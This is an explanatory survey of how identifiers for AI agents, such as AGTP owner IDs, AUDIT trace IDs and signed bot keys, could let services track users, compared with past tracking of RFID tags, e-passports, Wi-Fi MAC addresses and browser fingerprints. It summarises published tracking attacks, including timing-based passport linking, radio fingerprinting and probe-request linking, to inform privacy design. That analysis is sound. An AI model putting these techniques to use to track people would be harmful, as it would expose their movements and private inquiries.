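The first signature identifies only the agent platform to the shop, while the customer object identifies the customer the agent is working for. An agent that waits until checkout to send the customer object can compare prices without naming the customer, but if it sends the object on arrival, the shop can attach a name to every product the agent looks at and does not buy.

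### AGTP: an agent and an owner on every request

*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) requires two permanent identifiers on every request made through AGTP, a proposed protocol for requests by AI agents. The Agent-ID is a hash of a signed document that a governance platform issues when somebody sets up the agent, and it stays the same for as long as the agent operates. The Owner-ID leads to a record of the legal identity of the person or organisation accountable for the agent. It may be a company registration number or, where the law allows, a national identity number. Servers must reject any request that lacks an Owner-ID.

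This design gives every service both links in the path that He and colleagues describe, before anything has gone wrong, whereas the Chinese system does not disclose the principal's identity to services. If the traveller owned the agent, the clinic would receive a question about an illness together with an Owner-ID that leads to the traveller's legal name. If the operator owned it instead, all the operator's customers would share an Owner-ID, but the Agent-ID would still single out each agent, and Hood's records have an optional field for the person who delegated the request.

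AGTP also makes records hard to tamper with. Each response comes with a signed record that contains a hash of the same agent's previous record, or 64 zeros if there is none. If someone deletes or alters a record, the hash in the next record no longer matches. But when an airline's agent answers one customer and then another, the second customer's record contains the hash of the first customer's, so the two could compare records and tell that the agent had served them one after the other.

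Hood's proposal is an individual's draft that no IETF working group has backed, and the June 2026 version was valid until 3 December.

### AUDIT: records of the whole delegation chain

The identifiers so far mostly describe one agent's dealings with one service. Kühlewind and Birkholz consider what happens when several agents handle the same task. A user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a travel agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket they cannot cancel. To claim a refund, the user has to show which of the three agents made the mistake. Each company's logs cover only its own part, and nothing connects them.

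Under this proposal, each party would keep its own records in a common format. Interaction records contain what the user asked for and approved. Delegation records show which authority one party gave another and under what limits. Action records describe what each service was asked to do and what it did. Authorization records track changes in permission, such as an approval the user adds halfway through. Every record for the task has the same trace ID and a pointer to the event that led to it, so an auditor can gather all the records and follow the pointers back. If the records show that the user's agent passed on the request for a cheap fare and the travel agency's agent left it out, the agency is probably at fault.

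Under the proposal, services record the requests they receive, so accountability does not rely on agents giving accurate information about themselves. An independent auditing service can also enter important records in a log that nobody can change without being detected. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this would not help if a service refused to keep records or if all the parties colluded.

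For the records to match, requests have to carry the trace ID and the delegation chain, either in web headers or inside access tokens. This creates new links between services. The airline in the example would otherwise see only a booking from the travel agency's agent, but the chain also gives it an identifier for the user and for every agent that handled the task earlier. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that the trace ID also reveals roughly how large the task is, and that the pointers reveal its structure. They note that companies already use similar tracing data to profile accounts and that attackers use it for reconnaissance.

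The airline and the clinic could hold an identifier in common whether the traveller gave one instruction or three. A single instruction to arrange everything for the week could put the same trace ID in the requests to the airline, the clinic and the recruiter. Three separate instructions would produce three trace IDs, but the delegation chain could still begin with the same user ID each time.

The records may also reveal the user's prompts and the data that agents handled. Kühlewind and Birkholz want an option to log only a hash of a conversation and store the text elsewhere. Even then, an entry shows that an interaction took place and roughly when.

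They also suggest ways to weaken the links. One is to encrypt the trace ID so that only an auditor can read it. The agent would have to encrypt it afresh for each service, because an unchanging encrypted value would link requests just as well as the original. Another is to give each service a different identifier. An organisation could also replace the chain with a meaningless reference whenever a request leaves its systems, and keep its own record of what the reference stands for. The airline would then see only the reference, and an auditor would have to ask the travel agency to look it up. This protects the user, but the audit fails if the agency has lost its records or will not cooperate.

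None of this is close to becoming a standard. In May 2026, Kühlewind and co-proponents from Microsoft and the research institute Fraunhofer SIT asked the IETF for a meeting session as a step towards a working group (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind 2026). The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a new version of the architecture in September as an individual draft. Its field names are placeholders, and it leaves most privacy protections to later documents.

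### Comparing the schemes

An observer can't use an operator-level key shared by millions of people to track any one of them, but may be able to use an instance-level key to track one person for as long as the instance lasts. A single request can also carry several identifiers. For example, an agent might sign a request with its operator's key and include a delegation token or a trace ID. Meunier recommends considering the privacy of these layers together, because an observer can use whichever identifier the fewest people share. If a request includes a personal user ID, an observer can track that user even if millions of people share the operator's key.

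| Scheme | What it names | How long the identifier lasts | Who sees it | How many principals share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth with a shared address and keys | the operator or its product | as long as the operator keeps the address | every site that receives a signed request | all the operator's customers |
| Web Bot Auth with a key or address per user | the instance or the principal | until the key or address changes | every site that receives a signed request | one |
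| Decentralized identifier with credentials | an operator, an instance or a person | until the holder replaces it | services that receive it, and sometimes the issuer | one, or many if it names an operator |
| Delegation token | the agent and the user | minutes or hours for the token, but often years for the user ID | the issuer and the service that accepts the token | one |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | the agent platform, and the customer if the agent adds that information | one purchase for the one-time number, but longer for the platform's key and the customer's details | the shop | many for the platform's key, one for the customer's details |
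| AGTP | the agent and its owner | the agent's working life | every service that receives a request | one if a person owns the agent, possibly many if a company does |
| AUDIT | the task, the user and the agents in the chain | one task for the trace ID, but possibly longer for the user ID | every service in the chain, and auditors | one |

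## RFID tags: how a fixed number becomes a record of movements

Several of these schemes would let an agent show the same identifier to every service it contacts. Radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags raised a similar problem in the early 2000s, when retailers were considering putting them on clothes, medicines and groceries. A tag is a microchip with an antenna. Most tags have no battery and draw power from the radio signal of the device that reads them. Juels (2005) compares tags with barcodes in *RFID Security and Privacy*, a survey of the research. A barcode identifies the brand of a chocolate bar, while a tag adds a serial number that distinguishes that bar from millions of others.

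A basic tag sends its number to any compatible reader in range, and the person carrying it doesn't notice. That number can become a record of the person's movements in three steps:

1. A reader at a shop door picks up the same number on Monday and on Friday. If the tag is in a coat or a shoe, the shop can assume that the same person came back.
2. The owners of several readers pool their records, which turns separate visits into a route. By 2005 the company VeriSign had a service that combined different organisations' sightings of individual tags.
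3. The person pays by credit card while carrying the tag, so one shop can link the number to a name. Everything else recorded under that number, before or afterwards, now has a name too.

### Why the number need not contain personal data

The US passport card, which Americans can use at land borders and seaports, contains an RFID tag. The State Department answered privacy concerns partly by pointing out that the card would carry no personally identifiable information. But Koscher, Juels and colleagues (2009), in *EPC RFID Tag Security Weaknesses and Defenses*, found that the card gave out a unique number, which they could read from 50 metres away down a long hallway. They could also read a Washington State driving licence with a similar tag from at least two metres away in a wallet close to someone's body. The passport card came with a sleeve that blocked the signal, although a crumpled sleeve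 sometimes let it through.

The researchers also copied the numbers from both cards onto tags that anyone could buy. So although a stranger could use a card's number to follow the cardholder, a reading of that number did not prove that the real card had been there. Signed agent identifiers avoid the copying problem because the agent never sends its private key.

Replacing a tag's serial number with a random one does not prevent tracking if the random number stays the same. Encrypting the serial number once doesn't help either, because the encrypted value also stays the same. Tags that give only the type of product can still identify someone in combination, if only one person in a town has that make of shoes, watch and bag. Product codes could also let someone with an RFID reader find out which medicines a person has in a bag.

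### The defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to disable the tag permanently at the checkout, where a reader sends it a "kill" command with a PIN. This is very effective, but the customer can no longer use the tag to return the product without a receipt, and a library cannot kill the tags in books it expects back. Small shops may not have a reader.

The PIN is meant to stop strangers from killing tags. Nobody had set it on the Washington licences, so Koscher and colleagues could write their own. They did not try to kill a real licence, but they killed a copy that used the same model of chip. They also pointed out that an attacker could write a chosen PIN to a licence as a second identifier, which other readers could use to recognise the holder.

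A shop could instead put tags to sleep and let customers wake them at home, but then customers would have to manage a PIN for each tag. Foil blocks the signal and works well for a wallet, but not for a coat someone is wearing.

*The Blocker Tag* (Juels, Rivest and Szydlo, 2003) proposed a cheap tag that interferes with how readers identify tags when several are in range. In one common method, every tag in range sends the reader the first bit of its number. If some send 0 and others send 1, the reader follows each possibility in turn, continuing bit by bit until it has each complete number. A blocker tag sends both 0 and 1 every time, so the reader has to search through every possible number, and with 96-bit numbers it would never finish.

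The blocker does this only for numbers that begin with 1, so that it doesn't disable every reader nearby. Products in the shop have numbers that begin with 0, and the checkout changes that first bit to 1 when someone buys them. A blocker in the shopping bag protects the groceries on the way home, and a smart fridge can read them once they are out of the bag. But radio signals are unreliable, so a blocker may fail even when it is in the right place, and better readers might be able to filter it out. People could also use blockers to disrupt a shop's own readers.

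Weis, Sarma and colleagues (2004), in *Security and Privacy Aspects of Low-Cost Radio Frequency Identification Systems*, proposed locking a tag with a hash function *h*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The owner chooses a secret *x* and stores *y = h(x)* on the tag. The tag withholds its number until a reader sends *x*, which the tag checks by hashing it and comparing the result with *y*. But an owner with many tags needs to know which secret to send, so the tag may first have to give out *y*. Since *y* stays the same, strangers can use it to track the tag.

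To fix this, the tag can generate a new random number *R* for each reading and send *R* together with *h(k, R)*, where *k* is a secret key the tag shares with its owner's reader. Every reply is different, and a stranger cannot tell that two replies came from the same tag.

Juels proposed a simpler version for tags that cannot compute hashes. The tag stores a short list of pseudonyms and sends a different one each time it is queried. A reader with the whole list can recognise the tag, while other readers see numbers that seem unrelated. A stranger could collect the list by querying the tag repeatedly, so the tag replies more slowly when queries come too quickly. An authorised reader can also replace the list from time to time.

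### Recognising a tag that keeps changing

Changing replies also make the tag harder for its owner to recognise. The values *R* and *h(k, R)* do not identify the tag that sent them, so the owner's reader has to try the keys of all its tags until one gives the same hash. For a company with a million tags, each reading can take up to a million calculations.

One way to speed up the search is to arrange the keys in a tree. A tree with six levels, where each branch divides into ten, has room for a million tags. Each tag holds six keys, one per level, and the reader tries at most ten keys at each level, or 60 in total. However, tags on the same branch share some of their keys, so anyone who extracts the keys from one tag can partly identify others.

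In another approach, the tag and the reader both count the readings, so the reader can calculate the next few replies in advance and look them up. But every time a stranger queries the tag, its count moves ahead of the reader's. To correct for this, the tag in one design reports how many steps it has taken since its last authorised reading. But a stranger can query it hundreds of times and later recognise it by its unusually high count. In another design, the reply changes only after an authorised reading, which keeps the two counts matched but lets strangers track the tag between authorised readings. Juels concludes that every proposal for a faster search gives up some privacy or security, or needs something extra from the system.

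The search is necessary because the tag and the reader share a secret key. Public-key encryption avoids the search. In a scheme for banknotes by Juels and Pappu, the tag holds the note's serial number, encrypted so that only a law enforcement agency can read it. Shops and banks regularly re-encrypt the number, which changes what the tag sends without changing the serial number. The agency can decrypt any version without a search. The drawback is that shops and banks need special machines, because the tags are too weak to do the encryption themselves.

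An agent's computer could easily re-encrypt its identifier for every request, much as Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest for trace IDs. That would remove the search problem but not the need to trust whoever holds the key, who can follow the agent everywhere its requests are logged.

### Passports and cards that gave themselves away

Electronic passports have stronger protection than shop tags. Before a passport releases its data, the reader must prove that it has keys derived from the passport number, the holder's date of birth and the expiry date. The chip is also supposed to start each radio session with a new random identifier. *A Traceability Attack Against e-Passports* (Chothia and Smirnov, 2010) nevertheless describes a way to recognise a passport without reading its data.

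The attacker first records a message that a legitimate reader sends to the passport, for example at a border, and later replays it to an unknown passport. A passport checks whether a message was made with its own key, then whether it contains the random number for the current session. The replayed message fails the second check on the passport it was first sent to, and the first check on any other. French passports gave a different error message for each failure. The other passports gave the same error message for both, but took longer to reject a message made with their own key because they had to decrypt it before checking the random number. The delay was about 2.8 milliseconds for British passports and 7 for a Russian one.

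Chothia and Smirnov tested 10 passports from six countries with a reader that cost about $50. From the response times, they calculated that a single comparison would wrongly match or miss a passport at most 8.4% of the time, depending on the country, and that taking the best of three would reduce this to about 2%. They then compared passports with a database of recorded messages from all 10, and the program was right in all 20 tests. When the passports were moving, a single test had error rates of up to 32%, which fell to 10% after 100 measurements, taking less than a minute.

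The trade magazine RFID Journal responded with "So what?" in *Tracking People With RFID Passports* (2010). The attack does have practical limits. The attacker has to record a session with each target beforehand and then get a reader close to the passport, since even an illegally powerful reader would work only up to about 50 centimetres away. The attack therefore suits watching for a particular person at a doorway better than following a crowd. Chothia and Smirnov suggested making passports take equally long to reject both kinds of message, but this came too late for the tens of millions already in use. In *Breaking Unlinkability of the ICAO 9303 Standard for e-Passports using Bisimilarity*, Filimonov, Horne and colleagues later found that the standard itself allows sessions to be linked, so correcting individual countries' versions would not be enough.

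The radio signal can also identify a chip, whatever data it carries. Danev, Heydt-Benjamin and Čapkun (2009), in *Physical-layer Identification of RFID Devices*, studied 50 smart cards of the same make and model. They sent each card bursts of radio energy and signals of changing frequency, and recorded how it responded. Small manufacturing differences made the responses distinctive. The equal error rate, the point at which false matches are as common as missed ones, was 2.43% within one session and 4.38% across two sessions, with the cards removed and replaced in between. Results for eight passports were similar.

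These rates are good enough to check a card's claimed identity, but much less useful for finding one card among many. At 4.38%, a search among 1,000 other cards would produce about 44 false matches. The cards also had to lie in a fixed position next to the antenna, and the method failed at a distance of about one metre.

Two years later, Zanetti, Sachs and Capkun (2011), in *On The Practicality of UHF RFID Fingerprinting*, overcame some of these limits with a different kind of tag. Their equipment cost less than $3,200, fitted in a briefcase and worked at up to 2.75 metres, including on tags in the wallets and bags of people walking. They measured the exact rate at which each of 210 tags sent data. This gave only 5.39 bits per tag, enough to distinguish about 41 groups, but a person carrying five tags would have one of about 1.2 million combinations. They calculated that this could be enough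 to reconstruct customers' routes through a shopping centre, though they did not test it in one. Changes in temperature would make the tags harder to recognise. Changing a tag's number would not prevent this tracking, because the method doesn't use the number.

### An agent with one global identifier

Suppose the traveller's agent shows the same identifier to the airline, the clinic and the job site. The airline sees the identifier during several evenings of fare searches and again at booking, so it can tell which cheaper flights the traveller turned down. The clinic can connect a first question about treatment with a later one about cost. If all three use the same company to filter out unwanted bots, that company may hold all their logs under one number. Once the airline adds the name from the booking, those logs also connect the name to questions the agent asked the clinic weeks earlier.

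Websites could track agents by their identifiers more easily than RFID readers could track people by their tags. In 2005 an RFID reader cost several thousand dollars, and Juels considered tracking a limited concern for the time being because there were so few readers. Websites commonly log requests, so they would need no new equipment. Their logs would also show what the agent requested, whereas an RFID reader records where a tag was and when.

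Unlike an RFID tag, which answers any suitable reader without its bearer's knowledge, an agent can choose when to present a credential. It could ask the clinic a general question without one, identify itself to the airline only when it books, and keep a list of its disclosures for the traveller to inspect. It could also use a different identifier for each service. Juels drew a similar contrast between tags and mobile phones, which have an off switch and enough computing power to control who gets access.

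In practice, whoever configures the agent's software makes this choice. If the operator attaches the identifier to every request by default, the traveller may know no more about it than someone with an RFID tag sewn into their coat. The agent also controls only what it deliberately sends. The passports did not send their numbers to Chothia and Smirnov, who still recognised them by how long they took to reject a message.

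## Wi-Fi addresses: what randomization hides and what it leaves

Every phone or laptop with Wi-Fi has a MAC (media access control) address, a 48-bit number that identifies it to nearby equipment as the sender or recipient of a message. The manufacturer sets this number. The first half identifies the manufacturer, and the second half distinguishes the device from others by the same manufacturer. Like an RFID tag's number, a MAC address doesn't include the owner's name but can stay the same for years. But phones can easily replace it with a random one. Apple's phones began doing so in 2014, and researchers have since tested how much tracking this prevents.

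Wi-Fi messages carry the address unencrypted, even on networks with a password, because a device has to check whether a message is meant for it before decrypting it. Phones also send an address when they aren't connected to a network. To find one, they broadcast short messages called probe requests, and nearby access points (the boxes that provide Wi-Fi) reply. Anyone in range with an ordinary Wi-Fi card can record these messages. Litter bins in London did this in 2013. *Why MAC Address Randomization is not Enough*, by Vanhoef, Matte and colleagues, mentions such bins as an example of commercial tracking, since their owner wanted to learn about people's shopping habits.

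Some phones also revealed the names of saved networks when they searched for them. Vanhoef and colleagues studied three collections of probe requests and found that roughly a third of devices broadcast at least one network name. More than half of those devices broadcast a list that no other device shared.

### When the address changes

Apple introduced address randomization with iOS 8 in September 2014, and Microsoft, Google and the developers of Linux followed with their own versions. The Wi-Fi standard did not include a randomization method until 2018. Two of an address's 48 bits have fixed meanings (one shows that the manufacturer did not assign the address), so a device can choose up to 46 at random. The chance that two devices on a network will choose the same address is negligible, according to *State of Affairs for Randomized and Changing Media Access Control (MAC) Addresses* (Zúñiga,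 Bernardos and Andersdotter, 2025), an overview for the IETF.

The device's operating system controls when the address changes. Zúñiga and colleagues list several policies, and some systems combine them.

| When the device picks a new address | How long others can recognise it by the address |
|---|---|
| once, usually when it first starts | for the rest of its life |
| each time it restarts | until the next restart |
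| for each network | whenever it returns to that network |
| at intervals, typically about 12 hours | until the next change |
| for each session, such as a login | for that session |

At first, phones used random addresses only while searching for networks. iOS 8 did this only when the phone was asleep, and iOS 9 extended it to phones in use. Once a phone connected to a network, it went back to its real address. In *A Study of MAC Address Randomization in Mobile Devices*, Martin, Mayberry and colleagues (2017) considered this a smaller risk because people usually stay in one place while connected. Observers could still recognise the same phone at home and at the office.

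Windows 10 was the first widely used system that could keep a random address after connecting. It calculates one for each network:

address = first 48 bits of SHA-256(network name, real address, connection number, secret)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and the secret is a random 256-bit number that never leaves the computer. After hashing, the system adjusts the two address bits that have fixed meanings. The computer uses a different address for each network and keeps that address each time it returns. If the user removes the network from the computer's list and adds it again, the connection number changes, which changes the address.

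Microsoft left this feature off by default, but Google turned on a similar one in Android 10 (2019), and so did Apple in iOS 14 (2020). *Three Years Later* (Fenske, Brown and colleagues, 2021) found that a test version of iOS 14 replaced the address it used on each network after 48 hours, but Apple dropped this from the final release.

A phone that uses a different random address for each network can still be tracked, because phones recognise networks mainly by name and anyone can copy a name. For example, many universities use a network called "eduroam". Someone who sets up a hotspot with that name in a café can make a student's phone try to connect, and the phone will use the same address it uses on campus. The attacker can track the student with this random address just as well as with the phone's real one, which stays hidden.

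### How early randomization failed

Probe requests contain optional fields that list the Wi-Fi features a device supports, which differ between models. Vanhoef and colleagues found that these fields gave an average of 5.5 bits of identifying information among about 500 devices in a laboratory, 7.0 bits among about 10,000 around a railway station in Lyon, and 5.7 bits among about 160,000 in Rome. The fields stayed the same throughout the recording for about nine in ten devices. Their order also helped distinguish devices, because several devices did not follow the order that the standard prescribes.

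Each message also has a sequence number that goes up by one each time, and phones did not reset it when they changed address. If one address disappears after message 1,200 and a new one appears with message 1,201, the two probably belong to the same phone. Vanhoef and colleagues wrote a program that sorted messages by their optional fields, then linked those that arrived within 500 seconds of each other and had sequence numbers no more than 64 apart. The program could follow up to half of the devices for at least 20 minutes without error.

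The researchers simulated randomization by using devices with fixed addresses and hiding the addresses from the program, because they needed to know which messages came from the same device to check its answers. Martin and colleagues later objected that devices behave differently when they randomize. Most of the Android phones they observed sent one set of optional fields with the real address and another with random ones, so a program that relied on matching fields would have failed to link the random addresses to the real one.

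Another attack from 2016 used only timing, so removing the optional fields would not stop it. In *Defeating MAC Address Randomization Through Timing Attacks*, Matte, Cunche and colleagues used an off-the-shelf Wi-Fi card to record the gaps between a device's probe requests. Their program compared these gaps and grouped messages with similar patterns, even if the messages came from different addresses.

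Martin and colleagues ran the first large study of devices that were actually randomizing their addresses. Between January 2015 and December 2016 they recorded about 66 million probe requests from 2.6 million different addresses, and they tested individual phones in a shielded box. Most Android phones did not randomize at all, including every Samsung phone they observed. Nearly all the others still sent their real address from time to time. In the laboratory this happened whenever the user turned on the screen or the phone received a call. An observer could then follow the sequence numbers from the real address to the random ones. In total, about 96% of Android phones failed to hide their real address.

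Some Android phones also sent a code for Wi-Fi Protected Setup, a system for pairing devices. The code was a hash of the phone's real address, and there are few enough MAC addresses that an attacker can hash the likely ones in advance. Martin and colleagues built a 2.5-terabyte table of these hashes for the relevant manufacturers and used it to find the real addresses behind 3,187 of 3,188 codes, each in under a second. But only 29% of the random Android addresses came with such a code, so the attack affected fewer phones than earlier work had suggested.

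Apple's phones did much better, since they never used their real address to search for networks. But in 2016, iOS 10 began adding an Apple-specific field to every probe request. The field was identical on all Apple devices, so observers could not use it to tell one iPhone from another, but they could immediately see which random addresses belonged to Apple devices.

One attack worked on every device that Martin and colleagues tried. Wi-Fi devices can send each other a "request to send" message before transmitting data. If an attacker sent one to a phone's real address, the phone answered even while it was using a random address. The answer reveals only that the phone is nearby, although the paper describes the attack as a way to track all devices. The attacker must also already know the real address, which at the time they could get by listening while the phone was connected at its owner's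 home or workplace.

### What later phones fixed

Fenske and colleagues tested 264 phones of 160 models, made by 18 manufacturers between 2012 and 2020. They put each phone in a shielded box and recorded its probe requests, stopping after 200 requests or 20 minutes. A small robot tapped the screen with a stylus to simulate use.

Manufacturers had fixed most of the serious faults. Of the 21 models with both hardware and software from 2018 or later, 20 always used random addresses while searching for networks. The exception was a Motorola phone that used its real address while in use. Most of the newer phones also chose a new sequence number when they changed address, and the codes that revealed real addresses had disappeared from phones with Android 8 or later. Phones from some manufacturers no longer answered messages sent to their real addresses, but phones from others still answered them.

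Software updates often did not help older phones. Of 51 phones that the researchers could update to a major new version, 13 improved, 37 behaved as before and one got worse.

The optional fields had hardly improved. Nearly all the newer phones still sent a combination that narrowed them down to a small group of models. For example, the iPhone 7, 8 and X shared one combination, and the iPhone 11 had another. This reduces the number of phones an observer has to consider, but does not identify a person by itself. Fenske and colleagues did not test timing, so their results do not show whether Matte and colleagues' timing attack would still have worked.

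Work from 2024 to 2026 supports both findings. Most phones now hide their real addresses while searching, and *RateCount* (2025) starts from this fact in proposing a way to count the devices in an area. But the probe requests that phones send still help observers recognise devices. In *Compact Probe Request Fingerprinting with Asymmetric Pairwise Boosting*, Baccichet, Palmese and colleagues (2024) reduced the identifying parts of these requests to fingerprints that take up about a hundredth of the space earlier methods needed, which reduces the storage needed to track large numbers of devices.

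*Effectively Identifying Wi-Fi Devices through State Transitions* (2025) identifies devices by their behaviour, using a profile of how each device moves between stages of using Wi-Fi. In recordings of real traffic, these profiles still worked after a device changed its address, and they identified devices more accurately than the contents of probe requests did. Phones connected to a network are also recognisable, because they keep sending probe requests from the address they use on that network. Mishra, in *Fingerprinting connected Wi-Fi devices using per-network MAC addresses*, found that a few of these requests could be enough to recognise a phone on another network, where it had a different address.

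*Can Machine Learning Break Wi-Fi Privacy?* (2026) combines message contents, timing and signal strength, and concludes that current randomization is not enough. The signal strengths and 120,000 of the messages were simulated, so the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The recent studies make a good case that a determined observer can still link some random addresses, but they don't establish how many people that observer could follow through a real city.

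### How many traits it takes

Changing a device's address often fails to hide it because an observer can recognize the device by traits that stay the same. If N devices are present and those traits give the observer b bits of identifying information, about N × 2^−b other devices will match. Among a million devices, 15 bits leave about 31 other matches and 20 bits leave about one.

A new address hides a phone only among similar phones that change address nearby at around the same time. The 7 bits of identifying information that Vanhoef and colleagues measured in Lyon would leave about 7,800 matches among a million devices, but only about eight among the 1,000 devices that an observer at a station may have to consider. The observer can also ignore any device whose old address is still in use. If only 50 phones change address at about the same time, 7 bits will usually leave no other match.

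The formula also assumes that traits divide devices evenly, which they rarely do. Suppose 500 of 1,000 phones are the same popular model and look identical, while each of the other 500 is unique. Each popular phone reveals 1 bit and each unique phone about 10, so the average is 5.5 bits, as in the laboratory collection. The formula predicts 22 matches for every phone, but half the phones have 499 matches and the other half have none. Vanhoef and colleagues found a similar pattern, with many unique devices and small groups alongside a few very large groups.

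An attempt at privacy can put a device in a small group. Google cut the optional fields in its phones' probe requests to three so that they would reveal less. But Fenske and colleagues found that hardly any other manufacturer sent the same three, so observers could use them to recognise a Google phone. Google phones were also fairly uncommon, which made recognising one more useful for tracking.

### Identifiers that change at different times

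A device often sends several identifiers at once, and an observer can use one to keep track of the device when another changes. Becker, Li and Starobinski demonstrated this with Bluetooth in 2019. Many devices running Windows 10 or Apple's operating systems regularly broadcast messages containing a random address and other identifying values. These all changed from time to time, but not together, so an observer could recognise a device by an unchanged value when its address changed, and by the new address when that value changed later.

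Similar links can exist between a phone's radios. Martin and colleagues examined 3,576 Apple devices and found that the permanent Wi-Fi and Bluetooth addresses differed by exactly one in about 95% of them. An attacker who knew either address could usually guess the other within two tries.

Phones also send identifiers to the network after connecting. When a phone asks for an internet address, it may include its name. Fenske and colleagues found that some Samsung and OnePlus phones gave their model as the name by default, and a user who had chosen an unusual name would be even easier to recognise. The IETF and the IEEE, which sets the Wi-Fi standard, noticed this kind of problem when they tested randomization at their own meetings in 2014 and 2015. The IETF later recommended that a device simultaneously change its MAC address, its internet address and the identifier it uses to request an internet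 address.

### What randomization broke

Network equipment had long relied on MAC addresses staying the same. *Randomized and Changing Media Access Control (MAC) Addresses* (Henry and Lee, 2025) describes what happens when they change. Henry works for the equipment maker Cisco and Lee for the internet provider Comcast, so they know the problem from the network's side.

An access point stores a device's encryption keys and proof of login under its MAC address. If that address changes during a video call, the access point can't find the right keys, and the device has to reconnect. The network also reserves an IP address for each MAC address, often for some time after the device leaves. A phone that keeps changing its MAC address can therefore take up several IP addresses, and if many phones do this, the network may have none left for new devices.

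Rules set for a particular device can also fail when its address changes. A home router set to block a child's phone at night recognises the phone by its MAC address, so the block may not work once that address changes. A door that unlocks when it detects its owner's phone may stay locked. If an employee reports that the Wi-Fi failed yesterday, support staff cannot find the problem in the logs unless they know which address the laptop was using at the time.

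Henry and Lee suggest that devices should keep an address longer on networks they trust more. At home, a phone could keep a permanent address. In an office or shared housing, it could use different long-lasting addresses for different parts of the network, and at an airport it should use temporary ones. The law requires some public hotspot operators to identify devices, but Henry and Lee say the operators should not use the MAC address for this.

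### Recognising a device without exposing it

A network can recognise a returning device without using an identifier that everyone nearby can read. This is the purpose of IEEE 802.11bh, an amendment to the Wi-Fi standard that the IEEE published in June 2025. It offers two methods:

1. The network gives the device an identifier over an encrypted connection. On its next visit, the device uses a new random address and sends the identifier back in encrypted form.
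2. The device tells the network, again over an encrypted connection, which random address it will use next time. The network then recognises that address when the device returns.

With either method, bystanders see a different address on each visit and cannot tell from the address that the device has been there before. The network can apply the device's old settings, so a hotel guest doesn't have to log in again every morning. But the network's operator can still tell when the same device returns, and the amendment does not remove the other traits that bystanders can use to recognize a device. A separate IEEE group, 802.11bi, has been working on further privacy protections.

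The router also depends on the device to identify itself, and a child whose phone is on the block list has no reason to let it do so. The router could refuse all devices it doesn't recognise, but then the parents would have to approve each visitor's phone.

### Changing an agent's identifier

The traveller's assistant could get a new key every day, but this would give little protection if other details stayed the same. Suppose 10,000 people use the assistant to contact the airline each day. If its requests reveal the software version, the user's language and a preferred airport, which together provide 10 bits of identifying information, only about 10 other users will match. Another 4 bits, perhaps from the time of day, would leave fewer than one on average. The assistant's browser and browsing habits may supply many more bits.

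An operator could make the traveller harder to follow by changing every customer's key at the same moment and sending the same technical details for all of them. The operator would also have to change any session number or trace ID in a request at the same time as the key. A privacy mode that few customers turn on could have the same drawback as Google's short list of fields. Sending services a plain hash of an eight-digit customer number would not help much, because anyone who knows the method can hash all 100 million possible numbers and find the match. Adding a secret before hashing, as Windows does, prevents this.

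Agents could also use something like 802.11bh. The airline could give the traveller's agent a random code on its first visit, and the agent could choose when to return the code so that the airline recognised it. The clinic would issue a different code, so the two codes would not link the traveller's errands. But encryption protects agents less than it protects phones, because most websites already encrypt their traffic and the services that could track an agent are the ones that receive its requests. If a bot-filtering company issued one code for all its customers' websites, the code would become a shared identifier.

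A code like this is useful for agents that benefit from being recognised, for instance because the airline remembers their bookings or lets them send more requests. A banned agent can leave out the code and appear as a new visitor, unless the airline asks new visitors for a deposit or for proof that they have not already received a code.

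## Browser fingerprints and browsing habits

A website can often recognise a returning browser that sends no code, cookie or login, because the browser's settings and the device's hardware differ slightly from other people's. The combination of these traits is called a browser fingerprint. People's browsing habits can also identify them, even after the fingerprint changes. Researchers have studied both methods on large numbers of people. Agents that browse the web leave similar traces.

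### How a site builds a fingerprint

A browser sends headers with every request. These short lines of text give the browser's name and version, the operating system, the user's preferred languages and the compression formats the browser accepts. A script on the page can also ask for the screen size, the time zone and other settings. Websites have ordinary uses for this information. PITG's *Beyond cookies* (2025) mentions fitting a page to the screen, showing calendar times in the user's time zone and offering a dark background to people who prefer one.

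Fonts take more work to detect because a script has to test for them one at a time. It has the browser display some text in a particular font and measures the space the text takes up. If the computer doesn't have that font, the browser uses a standard one instead, and the text has the standard font's dimensions. Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry (2018), in *Hiding in the Crowd*, tested for 66 fonts this way. Some fonts take up exactly the same space as a standard one (Tinos matches Times New Roman, for example), so the researchers compared each font with three standard fonts, for a total of 198 tests per visitor.

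The script can also draw a picture in the browser and read back the pixels. Computers draw the same picture slightly differently, depending on their fonts, software and graphics hardware. The result is called a canvas fingerprint, after the part of a web page on which scripts draw. Gómez-Boix and colleagues used a picture containing two Swedish sentences full of unusual letters, some emojis, several curves and a few overlapping transparent ellipses. Other scripts measure small differences in how devices process sound.

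The site combines these values, usually by hashing them into one short value. On the next visit it runs the same tests and gets the same result if nothing has changed. As the survey *Browser Fingerprinting* (2019) points out, the method leaves no trace, because it stores nothing in the browser. Deleting cookies therefore doesn't remove a fingerprint.

### How many browsers are unique

Eckersley's *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (2010) reported the first large measurement of browser fingerprints. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, where he worked, ran a website where people could test their browsers. It collected 470,161 fingerprints in about three weeks, and 83.6% were unique. The fingerprints contained at least 18.1 bits of identifying information, so at most one in 286,777 other browsers would share the fingerprint of a browser chosen at random.

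Gómez-Boix and colleagues found a much lower figure. They collected 2,067,942 fingerprints over six months from a weather page and a political news page on one of France's 15 most popular websites, and 33.6% were unique (35.7% on computers and 18.5% on mobile devices). In a more recent study, about 60% of 8,400 Americans who agreed to share their browsers' details had a unique fingerprint, and the risk differed between demographic groups.

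Part of the difference comes from the samples. People who visit a site about online tracking tend to care about privacy, and they often have unusual computers. On AmIUnique, a test site similar to Eckersley's, 16.9% of desktop and laptop computers ran Linux, compared with 0.9% on the French site. Browsers had also changed. In 2010 the two most revealing traits were the list of installed plugins and the complete list of fonts, which a site could read through the Flash plugin. By 2017 browsers were dropping plugins.

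The French sample was also almost 250 times as large as the American one, so a browser that was unique among the 8,400 Americans might have matched many others in a sample that large. The 60% figure is therefore not evidence that browsers became easier to identify after 2018.

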